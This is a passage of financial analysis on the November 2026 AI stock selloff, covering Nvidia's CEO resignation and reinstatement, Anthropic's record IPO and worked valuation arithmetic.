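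Burry's comparison is harder to dismiss because Cisco was a valuable company. It sold much of the equipment for the early internet and was very profitable. Investors who bought its shares at their 2000 peak were right about the internet and Cisco's place in it. Cisco's revenue roughly tripled over the next 25 years, but its shares did not regain that peak until December 2025.

Cisco traded at more than 100 times its yearly earnings in 2000, so its shares could collapse even if earnings held up. Nvidia traded at a far lower multiple in 2025, and a lower one still in November 2026. Its shares would fall as far as Cisco's did only if its earnings collapsed, which could happen if its customers could no longer raise the money they used to buy chips. The skeptics' case is therefore stronger when it rests on financing, as Eisman's does, than when it rests on price-earnings ratios.

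### How much revenue a trillion dollars requires

For companies with little profit yet, investors can turn the question around and ask how much revenue would justify the price. Take a company with a market value of $1 trillion and an investor who wants it to earn 20% of that price each year. It needs $200 billion of profit after tax. At a tax rate of 17%, that means $241 billion before tax. If the company keeps 40% of its revenue as operating profit, and has no interest to pay, it needs

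1,000 × 0.20 ÷ (0.83 × 0.40) ≈ $602 billion

of revenue a year. Amazon's cloud business, which took in $46 billion in the third quarter, would have to more than triple to reach that.

| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue required |
|---|---|
| None | $602 billion |
| Return of 10% | $301 billion |
| Return of 5% | $151 billion |
| Operating margin of 60% | $402 billion |
| Operating margin of 20% | $1,205 billion |
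| Tax rate of 21% | $633 billion |

The result depends mostly on the required return and hardly at all on the tax rate. A 20% return is a very strict requirement, because a company meets it only if its shares trade at five times earnings or less. At July's 19.7 times earnings, the S&P 500 earned about 5% of its price. Nearly every large US company would fail the 20% test, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

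The margin depends partly on how long chips last, which was Burry's worry. Suppose a company has $100 billion of revenue, $100 billion of chips and $40 billion a year of other costs. If it writes the chips off over five years, they cost $20 billion a year and its operating profit is $40 billion. If the chips last only three years, they cost $33.3 billion a year, the margin drops from 40% to 26.7%, and the required revenue rises by half, to $904 billion. Paul O'Brien pointed out in October that rents for old chips were rising, which suggests that chips were lasting longer than Burry feared.

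Allowing for growth weakens the test much more. An investor who wants 20% a year needs the shares to be worth 1.2⁵ times as much in five years, or about $2.49 trillion, but doesn't need the company to earn $200 billion now. If buyers pay 20 times earnings in five years, the company will need $124 billion of profit and $375 billion of revenue by then.

The table shows what the investor would earn per year on a company with $100 billion of revenue today, assuming the same tax rate and margin, no dividends and no new shares.

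| Yearly revenue growth | Return if buyers later pay 20 times earnings | Return if they pay 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | −8.5% |
| 20% | 10.6% | −0.2% |
| 30% | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 29.0% | 16.5% |

At the same current revenue, a $1 trillion price can be a bargain or a serious mistake, depending on how fast the company grows and how investors value it five years from now. Marks distrusts such forecasts. Amazon's cloud revenue was growing at 39%, so 30% growth is not absurd, but few companies of that size have sustained it for five years.

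Small changes in the forecast also have large effects on the price. If investors still want 20% a year but lower their growth estimate from 30% to 25%, the company's value today falls by

1 − (1.25 ÷ 1.30)⁵ ≈ 17.8%

That is about as much as the Nasdaq lost between its October high and November 20. Most companies in the index depend far less on distant growth, so it would take a larger change to reduce their value by as much. A modest loss of confidence could justify a steep fall in the AI companies that depend on it, even without bad news about current sales.

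## The resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia lost about 28% of its market value between November 11 and November 20, despite reporting strong quarterly results during that period. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. The board reinstated him on November 23, and the shares rose 31.5% that day. Because both announcements have exact dates, Nvidia's share price allows a cleaner test of cause and effect than the election does.

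### From the first reports to the resignation

The reports appeared on the weekend of November 7, just after the previous week's rout. Cole (2026), in *Who is Alice Huang?*, relayed a New York Times report that Beijing had recruited Alice Huang, an executive at a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, to gather intelligence on Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Nvidia described their contacts as routine business meetings, and Beijing called the allegations "groundless speculation," according to Sam in *US Intelligence Memo Claims Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had Romantic Relationship*. No public evidence had established that the alleged spying took place.

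On Sunday, November 8, [company] announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate with help from outside lawyers. The board said it had confidence in [chief executive] and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. In an email to employees titled *A Message to Our Company*, [chief executive] admitted having been unfaithful to his wife, apologized, and promised to cooperate. He left the security questions to the investigation.

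Two days later, according to Nvidia, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The Republican leaders of three House committees asked Jensen Huang to explain his dealings with Alice Huang, according to TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. President Trump said the FBI was investigating romantic and business ties between the two, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

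On Thursday, November 12, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her old job. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip design software company Synopsys, became the first chair in Nvidia's history. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in its announcement or its filing with the US securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026). CBS News reported that the board had been preparing to oust Huang, so he may have left before the directors could remove him.

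### Megaspeed and the export controls

The relationship mattered to shareholders because Alice Huang worked for Megaspeed International, a data center company whose purchases from Nvidia had worried US officials. She became its managing director in 2023, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. The company had existed in Singapore since 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, Cole reported.

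US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but a data center company in Singapore can buy them. Someone can then smuggle the chips into China, or the owner can rent out their computing power to Chinese users over the internet. Inspectors can look for smuggling by counting the chips in the data center, but it is harder to identify the real customer in a rental contract.

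Published figures on Megaspeed differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* reports that the company is accused of smuggling $2 billion of AI chips. *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that ties Alice Huang to more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip sales involving China. Both amounts could be right, because the larger one covers sales that may have been partly or wholly legal.

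If a customer lies about where chips are going, Nvidia can present itself as a victim. That defense is weaker if the chief executive was close to someone who ran the customer, because investigators will ask what he knew. Nvidia's board responded to this problem on November 17 by setting up a three-director committee to oversee export compliance and national security. According to Nvidia, its trade compliance team now reports directly to the committee, which will meet at least four times a year.

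### The reinstatement and its critics

On the quarterly earnings call the same day, Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (2026). Six days later, the board voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Nvidia gave three reasons for the decision. After a series of meetings, the directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and his ability to lead. They believed his return was in the interest of shareholders, employees, partners and customers. And after hearing from senior levels of the US government, they were confident that he posed no national security risk. Jones stayed on as chair.

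The claim about shareholders is the easiest to defend, given how much they gained that day. The directors judged Huang's candor before Kim's investigation had finished. If it turns up something that Huang did not tell them, they will have to explain why they didn't wait.

The government's assurance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the administration wanted Huang back. In a post quoted in Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026), Trump wrote that the government had no reason to see a security risk. Less than two weeks earlier, he had said that the FBI was investigating, and the assurance can't replace the result of that inquiry. Trump had also publicly urged the board to take Huang back, and on November 23 he told CNBC, "I made the deal." According to a source cited by The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026),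 he had used Vice President JD Vance as an emissary to ease the board's concerns.

Members of Congress from both parties criticized the decision and called for tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips, The Straits Times reported. Others objected on corporate governance grounds. News organizations had also reported an affair between Huang and an Nvidia executive. Dotson said most companies would customarily fire someone for that. The board's statement did not mention it. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, compared the episode to OpenAI's removal and quick return of Sam Altman in 2023. In both cases, the directors found that investors or employees considered one person close to irreplaceable, which makes it hard for a board to supervise him.

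When Nvidia announced the reinstatement, it said the directors' investigation would continue until it was complete. The company was also cooperating with government inquiries and looking for its first chief compliance officer. On December 3, senators were still questioning Huang about the suspected diversion of chips.

### Nvidia's share price at each step

After the resignation, Nvidia's shares fell at the opening on November 12 by 12% or 14%, depending on the news organization, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). They recovered most of that loss during the day and closed down 4.34% at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

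*英伟达对手公司大涨，散户30分钟抄底英伟达1.1亿美元* (谢, 2026) reports that individual investors bought $110 million of Nvidia shares within 30 minutes. Those purchases can't explain much of the recovery, because the company's market value rose by about $400 billion as the stock's loss narrowed from 14% to 4.34%. Larger investors must also have bought shares or decided against selling.

On Friday, November 13, Nvidia fell about another 2%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) reported that the bank HSBC had stopped recommending the shares and cut its price target from $360 to $170.

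The price a week later follows from the size of the rebound. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia* put Nvidia's gain in market value on November 23 at $954 billion, a record for any US company. Before that gain, the company was therefore worth

954 ÷ 0.3148 ≈ $3,030 billion

or about $125 for each of its roughly 24.2 billion shares. Dotson reported that the shares had fallen almost 33% since Huang's admission, so the last close before it must have been about $187. He dates the first reports to November 10, but the board had already responded to them on November 8, which makes Friday, November 6, the right starting point.

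| Date | News | Nvidia's close | Change in Nvidia | Chip shares | Nasdaq Composite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 6 | Last close before the reports | about $187 | – | – | – | Dotson |
| November 11 | Last close before the resignation | $173.73 | about −7% since November 6 | – | +3.6% since November 6 | Xinhua |
| November 12 | Huang resigns | $166.19 | −4.3% | AMD +5.9%, Broadcom +5.5% | −0.4% | Xinhua |
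| November 13 | HSBC downgrades Nvidia | about $163 | about −2% | AMD −8.8% | −0.9% | Xinhua |
| November 20 | Last close before the return | about $125 | about −23% since November 13 | – | −10.0% since November 13 | Kiplinger |
| November 23 | Board reinstates Huang | about $165 | +31.5% | Chip index +14% | +6.5% | The Straits Times |

Combs (2026), in *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*, put the jump at the opening on November 23 at roughly 30%, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Nvidia surges 30% after Jensen Huang reinstated as CEO*, gave the same figure for early trading. Both fit the close of 31.48%. An investor who bought at the opening, 30% above Friday's price, earned only about 1% by the end of the day:

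1.3148 ÷ 1.30 − 1 ≈ 1.1%

Nearly all of the gain therefore went to people who already owned the shares. The Nasdaq was up 7% early in the day and closed up 6.51%.

Even after gaining 31.5%, Nvidia closed on November 23 about 5% below its price on the eve of the resignation.

### Separating Nvidia's own move from the sector's

A company's shares rise and fall partly with those of similar companies. To estimate the effect of news about the company itself, an analyst subtracts the sector's return for the day:

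own move = company's return − sector's return

The best choice of sector for Nvidia is an index of chip shares, which rose 14% on November 23:

31.5 − 14 = 17.5 percentage points

Measured against the Nasdaq, Nvidia's own move was 25 points. For November 12, the Nasdaq and the average gain of AMD and Broadcom, Nvidia's main competitors in AI chips, give very different answers:

−4.3 − (−0.4) = −3.9 points

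−4.3 − 5.7 = −10.0 points

The second result overstates the damage to Nvidia because subtracting the competitors' gain counts the same news twice. 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시 동반 하락⋯젠슨 황 퇴진에 엔비디아 4.3%↓*, reported that AMD and Broadcom rose that day because investors hoped Nvidia's trouble would help them win some of its customers. trend.at's *Nvidia-Aktie fällt um 4 % nach Rücktritt von Huang* (2026) also described investors moving money from Nvidia into other large chip shares.

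The hope for AMD ended on Friday, when its shares fell 8.75%, more than they had gained on Thursday. Over the two days, AMD lost 3.4%, Nvidia about 6.3% and the Nasdaq 1.3%. By these figures, Nvidia's own loss was 3 percentage points measured against AMD and 5 measured against the Nasdaq, so the lower estimate for November 12 was more accurate.

For November 23 the subtraction has the opposite flaw. Huang's return was the main reason other chip shares rose, and taking away their gain removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Nvidia is also in the chip index itself. If it makes up a share *w* of the index, its lead over the other companies is

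(Nvidia's return − index return) ÷ (1 − *w*)

With a weight of 10%, for example, the 17.5 points become 19.4. The news therefore probably moved Nvidia's shares by more than 17.5 points, but the exact figure depends on how much chip shares would have risen without it.

Comparing prices from before the resignation with prices after the return avoids much of this problem. Nvidia and the Nasdaq both fell about 5% from November 11 to November 23, so relative to the market, the return canceled the whole effect of the resignation.

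### Loss of a leader

That cancellation is strong evidence that investors had marked Nvidia down for losing Huang, though they did so slowly. Nvidia lost only about 4 points relative to the Nasdaq on the day he resigned, but about 13 in the week of November 16. Many investors may have expected him to return until Jones ruled it out on November 17. Other bad news for AI shares came out that week, so Huang's absence may not account for all 13 points.

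Some investors worried more about Nvidia's customers than about its products. Xinhua reported that Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, called the resignation a "short-term death blow to the industry" because he thought it would end Nvidia's loans and guarantees to its customers. Nvidia had promised a $105 billion guarantee for SB Energy's data center alone. On November 12, CoreWeave fell 6.9% and the neocloud IREN fell 6.5%. When Huang returned, CoreWeave rose 22.3%, AMD 6.9% and Broadcom 3.0%, according to Kiplinger and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

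Companies that depend on Nvidia's support gained far more than its competitors, which fits Hayes's argument. Micron, which supplies memory for AI chips, rose about 19%. However, Hayes had no announcement to support the argument. The board had said that customer commitments would continue without interruption, and Nvidia announced larger commitments to its suppliers in the week after Huang left.

Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the insurer Nationwide, thought the price changes made no sense. He told Kiplinger that trillions of dollars were "moving on emotion, not fundamentals." One way to judge this is to ask how much faster Nvidia would have to grow with Huang in charge. Suppose investors expected its profits to grow 20% a year for five years with him and 16.2% without him, and would pay the same multiple of earnings at the end:

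(1.20 ÷ 1.162)⁵ − 1 ≈ 17.5%

Almost 4 points a year is a lot to credit to one person when the engineers and the product plans stay the same, though a founder who has led a company for 33 years might make that much difference, particularly if he persuades customers to place orders years ahead. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, argued that AI was "way bigger" than one company and that customers would switch to AMD or Google if Nvidia's chips fell behind, Xinhua reported. By his reasoning, a change of chief executive could hurt Nvidia badly without changing total demand for chips.

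### Possible export penalties

Nvidia's shares had already fallen about 7% between November 6 and November 11, while the Nasdaq rose 3.6%. Huang was still in charge then, and the company had said he would stay. On November 23, the day he returned, Nvidia's shares still closed about 12% below their November 6 price, while the Nasdaq was only 2% below.

The lasting gap of about 10 points fits a worry that his return could not remove, and the Megaspeed allegations are the obvious candidate. At Nvidia's value of about $4.5 trillion on November 6, 10% comes to $450 billion. A fine can't explain a loss of that size. US export law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so even if every dollar of the reported $7.5 billion of sales broke the rules, the maximum would be

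2 × 7.5 = $15 billion

or about a third of 1% of the company's value.

Lost sales could cost far more. If Congress made it harder to sell chips to data centers in Southeast Asia, and this permanently cut Nvidia's profit by a tenth, its shares should be worth about a tenth less. Huang's return may even have made tighter rules more likely, judging by the reaction in Congress. But the gap is only a rough measure of this risk. Some investors probably sold in the days before Huang resigned because they expected him to go, and others may have stayed away after he returned because the investigation could still force him out.

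### Nvidia's weight in the indexes

Nvidia's size explains why its troubles moved the Nasdaq, but not why its own shares fell. On November 11 it was worth about $4.2 trillion, roughly 11% of the combined value of the companies in the Nasdaq-100. By that weight, its fall the next day took

0.11 × 4.34 ≈ 0.48 points

off the index. The Nasdaq-100 lost only 0.30%, trend.at reported, so the other companies gained slightly on balance, with help from Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Headlines about a falling market on the day of the resignation were really about one company.

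An index fund does not have to sell Nvidia when the price drops, because the value of its holding falls in step with the company's weight in the index. A drop in such a large stock therefore lowers the value of millions of retirement accounts without automatically causing more selling.

Nasdaq-100 companies gained more than $2 trillion in market value on November 23, and Nvidia accounted for $954 billion, a little under half. The rest is harder to attribute directly to Huang's return. Glen Smith, chief investment officer at GDS Wealth Management, said the return removed "a key level of uncertainty" from the AI trade, Xinhua reported. But oil also fell to its lowest price since August that day, and many shares were likely to rebound anyway after the Nasdaq's 10% drop in one week.

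The scandal also came too late to explain Nvidia's early losses. Hackett put the company's six-week loss in market value at $2.7 trillion. Nvidia had lost about $1.2 trillion of that by November 6, before the first report about Alice Huang, and it lost roughly $900 billion more in the week of November 16.

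## Anthropic's share sale and the week of November 16

The Nasdaq Composite lost 10% from November 16 to 20, almost twice its loss in all of October. That week, Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled in a year, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, completed the largest IPO in history. Similar news had ended earlier scares, but this time most AI shares kept falling.

### Trading from Monday to Friday

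On Monday the Nasdaq fell about 2.5%. On Tuesday software companies led the losses. Salesforce fell 9.45%, while Nvidia, which was due to report results that evening, fell only 0.44%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

On Wednesday the Nasdaq rose 0.42% and the Dow fell 1.11%. Hopes for Anthropic's IPO helped the Nasdaq, according to 정's *뉴욕증시 혼조⋯다우 1.11%↓·나스닥 0.42%↑* (2026), and AMD rose 5.31%. The Dow fell partly because the health insurer UnitedHealth lost 10.21%, 凤凰网 reported. Minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting, published that afternoon, showed that almost all officials had thought another interest rate increase would probably be appropriate in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

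Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday and rose, but more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, ABC News reported. Friday was the worst day of the week. Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost 7.11%, and AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Nvidia fell 14.01%. Consumer staples, which includes food and household goods, was the only sector to rise.

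Monday's closes in the table come from adding Tuesday's losses back to Tuesday's closes.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 13 | 25,136.27 | 7,561.67 | 52,347.55 | Xinhua |
| November 16 | 24,509.75 (−2.5%) | 7,416.59 (−1.9%) | 51,608.17 (−1.4%) | Xinhua |
| November 17 | 24,328.38 (−0.7%) | 7,340.53 (−1.0%) | 50,759.42 (−1.6%) | Xinhua |
| November 18 | 24,429.89 (+0.4%) | 7,323.63 (−0.2%) | 50,198.17 (−1.1%) | Xinhua |
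| November 19 | 23,879.20 (−2.3%) | 7,175.83 (−2.0%) | 49,097.06 (−2.2%) | ABC News |
| November 20 | 22,617.73 (−5.3%) | 6,910.39 (−3.7%) | 48,147.33 (−1.9%) | Xinhua |
| Whole week | −10.0% | −8.6% | −8.0% | |

Interest rates are a weak explanation for these losses. Traders already put the chance of a December rate increase at almost 87% on November 13, and the minutes and other news only raised it to about 95%. The yield on the 10-year US government bond fell during the week, from about 5.14% to 5.05% on Thursday and briefly to 4.91% on Friday, which would normally make future profits more valuable. Friday's drop was partly a result of the selloff, since investors were buying bonds for safety, but yields had already fallen by Thursday.

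### Nvidia's results and the $130 billion forecast

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, up 103% from a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Analysts had expected revenue of about $109 billion. For the current quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. Even the bottom of that range, $126.1 billion, was above the roughly $125 billion analysts had expected. The company also raised its sales target for the next fiscal year by tens of billions of dollars, according to Oreskovic's *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (2026).

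Before the market opened on Wednesday the shares were up almost 4%. They closed down 2.9% at $150.96, their lowest level since June 2025.

The forecast was less impressive than it looked, because the current quarter has an extra week, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026) noted. A normal quarter has 13 weeks, so average weekly revenue was

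115.8 ÷ 13 ≈ $8.9 billion in the quarter just ended

130 ÷ 14 ≈ $9.3 billion in the forecast

That is growth of about 4%, down from 20% in the quarter just ended. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At the midpoint of that range, gross profit per week would not grow.

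Nvidia's forecast was probably cautious. The company had just beaten the midpoint of its previous forecast by 7%, and the new one assumes no sales of data center computing products to China. If Nvidia beat the new midpoint by 7% too, weekly revenue would grow 12%, which is still a clear slowdown. Eric Parnell, chief market strategist at Great Valley Advisor Group, told ifeng.com (凤凰网) that in a boom like this, even slightly slower profit growth could quickly pull down such shares. He also thought the industry's problems with capital spending and debt were unchanged.

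People worried about debt could cite Nvidia's sales figures. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products. Sales to other data center customers, including neoclouds and industrial and business buyers, almost tripled to $47.5 billion and made up more than half of the growth over the year. Nvidia had also increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, three times the revenue it forecast for the quarter. If customers who depend on loans canceled their orders, Nvidia could be left with parts it had promised to buy.

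Some investors may also have doubted Nvidia's figures, in which case strong revenue would not have reassured them. Nvidia normally files its full quarterly accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on the day it announces results. This time it promised them in "the coming weeks." By Wednesday, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the SEC was investigating the company, 정 wrote. A late filing does not prove that anything is wrong, and the directors' inquiry into Jensen Huang may have caused the delay.

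The SEC inquiry is a poor explanation for most of Nvidia's 14% fall on Friday. Investors had known about it for two days, and AMD, Micron and Broadcom, which were not part of the reports, each lost more than 10% that day. Nvidia fell less than 4 percentage points further than those companies.

### How banks priced Anthropic's shares

A company going public hires banks, called underwriters, to find buyers before its shares have a market price. It publishes a price range before its managers present the business to investors, who tell the banks how many shares they want and at what price. The evening before trading starts, the company and the banks set one price and divide the shares among these investors. Everyone else has to buy on the exchange the next day, at whatever price the new owners will accept.

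Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83*. That would have raised at most $64.4 billion. Investors ordered so many shares that Anthropic could increase both the number and the price. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.34 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to the company, before the banks' fees, and the other $2 billion went to existing shareholders. The sale broke the record set by SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June.

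The underwriters also had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares. Banks commonly use such an option to steady the price. They first sell the extra shares without owning them. If the price rises, they use the option to get the shares they owe. If it falls below the offer price, they can buy those shares on the exchange instead, which supports the price.

Banks often set the offer price below what they expect buyers to pay on the first day. Investors want some reward for buying shares that have never traded, and neither the banks nor the company want the price to drop at once. The company pays for this caution. Anthropic's shares closed on their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, so the sellers could in theory have received

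(97.17 − 83) × 980 million ≈ $13.9 billion

more. A first-day jump is therefore good news for the investors who were given shares at the offer price, and a cost to the sellers.

At the opening price of $111.50, the same calculation gives $27.9 billion, but Anthropic could not have collected that much. An opening price only has to balance the orders of people who want to trade at that moment. Most owners of a newly listed company usually have to wait months before they can sell, so a limited number of eager buyers can push up the price. To sell all 980 million shares, Anthropic had to find a price that far less eager investors would also pay.

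Reports of the company's market value seem to contradict each other. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Yet Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a lower value at a higher share price. The difference probably lies in the number of shares:

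1,500 ÷ 83 ≈ 18.1 billion shares

1,300 ÷ 97.17 ≈ 13.4 billion shares

The larger number is "fully diluted," meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. By that count, Anthropic was worth nearly $1.8 trillion at Thursday's close and had sold only about 5% of its shares.

### Anthropic's first days on the exchange

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported an opening gain of 34% and a high of $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The price slid for the rest of the day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Drops 6.6% as AI-Complex Selling Hits Partners* (2026) reported that it fell another 8.5% on Friday and was slightly lower again by Monday afternoon.

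| Time | Price | Against the offer price | Against the high | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer | $83.00 | – | −28% | Anthropic |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% | −3% | CBS News |
| November 19, high | $114.99 | +39% | – | CBS News |
| November 19, 2:20 p.m. | about $95 | +14% | −17% | CBS News |
| November 20, close | about $89 | +7% | −23% | Xinhua |
| November 23, 2:40 p.m. | $87.22 | +5% | −24% | 24/7 Wall St. |

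By Friday's close the shares had fallen almost a quarter from their high but were still above the price the first buyers had paid. They would have had to fall 27.8% from the high to reach that price.

That same evening, an investor who had received shares at the offer price was up 7%, while one who had bought at the opening price was down 20%. Individual investors were in both groups. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the offering for them, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026), but those who received no shares in the offering had to buy at the market price.

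Lang and Goldfarb (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street*, wrote that the offering had "fizzled." The AI skeptic Gary Marcus thought it was becoming one of the most embarrassing in history. On Friday, though, only people who had bought on the exchange were losing money. The IPO had been very successful at raising money for Anthropic, which keeps it whatever happens to the share price. Marcus's view looked more accurate on Tuesday, November 24, when the shares fell below $83, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). From then on the first buyers were losing money too, and the price set by the banks no longer looked too low.

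### Whether the offering drained money from other AI shares

A huge IPO can hurt other shares if investors sell them to pay for the new ones. Buyers paid $81.34 billion, and some of them probably sold Nvidia or Microsoft stock to raise the money. On Thursday Anthropic rose while nearly everything else fell, as would be expected from such a shift.

However, Lang and Goldfarb reported that the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value that week, and the offering was about 2% of that. For the offering to explain the whole loss, each dollar that investors moved into Anthropic would have had to lower the value of other companies by $49. Even if each dollar had lowered it by $5, which would be a strong reaction, the offering would account for about $400 billion, or a tenth of the loss.

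The offering was also small compared with normal trading. If investors trade $800 billion of US shares a day, roughly the level of recent years, the offering equaled a tenth of one day's trading. This comparison slightly understates the potential harm, because ordinary trading includes willing buyers as well as sellers, while investors raising cash for an IPO all want to sell.

Anthropic expected the sale to close on Friday, November 20, so buyers needed their cash by then. A US investor who sells shares normally receives the money on the next business day, which means anyone selling shares to pay for the offering had to do it by Thursday. Such selling therefore does not easily explain Friday's decline, which made up half of the Nasdaq's loss for the week. Nor do purchases of Anthropic shares on the exchange, because those buyers paid other investors, who could put the money into other shares.

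Investors selling other holdings to buy Anthropic shares may have added to the losses from Monday to Thursday, but these sales can't have been a main cause of the week's fall.

### What it means to lose $4 trillion

Market value counts every share at the latest price, including the great majority that nobody traded, so it can fall by $4 trillion without that much cash leaving the market. The drain theory is tempting partly because such a loss sounds like money that has gone somewhere. Suppose a company has 1 billion shares at $100 each, and bad news leads investors to trade 1 million of them at $90. The buyers pay the sellers $90 million, and the company's market value falls by $10 billion, although no cash has left the market.

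Anthropic's share price fell by about $8.26 on Friday. With 13.4 billion shares, the company lost about $110 billion of market value, more than it had raised in the offering. Its bank balance did not change, but its shareholders could now get less by selling their shares or borrowing against them.

The $4 trillion figure is plausible. If a 10% fall erased that much, the companies in the index were worth about $40 trillion the Friday before, which is in line with the value of the largest of them earlier in the month. Nvidia alone lost roughly $900 billion. On Friday, the Nasdaq went from 637 points up for the year to 624 points down.

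Lang and Goldfarb thought investors might once have shrugged off each of the recent setbacks: public opposition to data centers, Huang's departure and the slide in Anthropic's shares. Alex Witten, co-head of Americas equities at the bank Nomura, told them that there had been too little good news to make up for the bad, rather than one decisive moment. His description fits the week, though it is hard to test. The first two setbacks were at least a week old by Friday, and Anthropic's shares were still above their offer price, so none of the three explains the timing of the worst day.

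### Capital Economics and Goldman Sachs

That Friday, James Reilly, senior markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, wrote that the falls in technology shares and the S&P 500 "have further to run." Three days earlier, Goldman Sachs had forecast that the S&P 500 would rise 17% to 8,700 by the end of 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reported both views in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO*.

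Goldman's target became much more demanding within days. From Friday's close the index would have to rise

8,700 ÷ 6,910 − 1 ≈ 26%

to reach it. Reilly and Goldman could still both be right, since they were looking at different periods. If the index lost another 10% first, it would then need a gain of 40% by the end of 2027.

They disagreed more about company profits than about share prices. Ben Snider, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, expected earnings to keep driving returns. Yet Goldman's own research credited AI capital spending with about half of the year's growth in S&P 500 earnings, and estimated that the boom had lifted those earnings 25% above their trend. If they returned to the trend, they would fall by

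1 − 1 ÷ 1.25 = 20%

If the price-earnings ratio stayed the same, the index would drop to about 5,530. Investors would probably also pay a lower multiple in such a slump. Goldman's research therefore gives a good idea of how much investors could lose if Reilly is right, although its strategists did not expect a slump.

Goldman also had business at stake. Anthropic named two banks, Goldman and Morgan Stanley, as sources for its prospectus, and both published optimistic forecasts the day before the company set its price. Both had a reason to want investors to be confident that week, though that doesn't make either forecast wrong.

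On Thursday the S&P 500 dropped below its 200-day moving average, the average of its last 200 closing prices. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial counted nearly 300 such drops since 1928, and the index typically took four days to climb back. But when prices had already been swinging widely, as they had in November 2026, 60% of the drops were followed by a further decline of at least 10%, compared with 35% in calmer periods. Turnquist was watching whether the index would hold near 7,000, and on Friday it closed 90 points below that.

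David Lefkowitz of UBS still expected new highs within months, but he said companies would have to increase their AI income quite quickly before investors trusted the spending.

On Monday, when Huang returned to Nvidia, the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. The gain counts against Reilly only if he meant the next few days. He had also written that different parts of the AI industry "no longer move as one," and Monday's trading supported this. By mid-afternoon, Anthropic was below its Friday close, while Nvidia was heading for a gain of almost a third.

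## How the losses spread, and the market from November 24 to December 4

The selloff did more damage in Taiwan and South Korea than in the United States, while European shares ended November only slightly lower. On the worst days, investors in New York sold nearly everything. They became more selective after Nvidia's chief executive returned on November 23. On December 4, most companies in the S&P 500 rose even though the index fell 1.5%.

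### From New York to Asia

The most direct link between these markets is the supply chain. Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces the processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make memory. Nvidia spent about 25% of its revenue on making its products in the latest quarter, so if a customer canceled a $10 billion order, its suppliers could lose up to $2.5 billion in sales.

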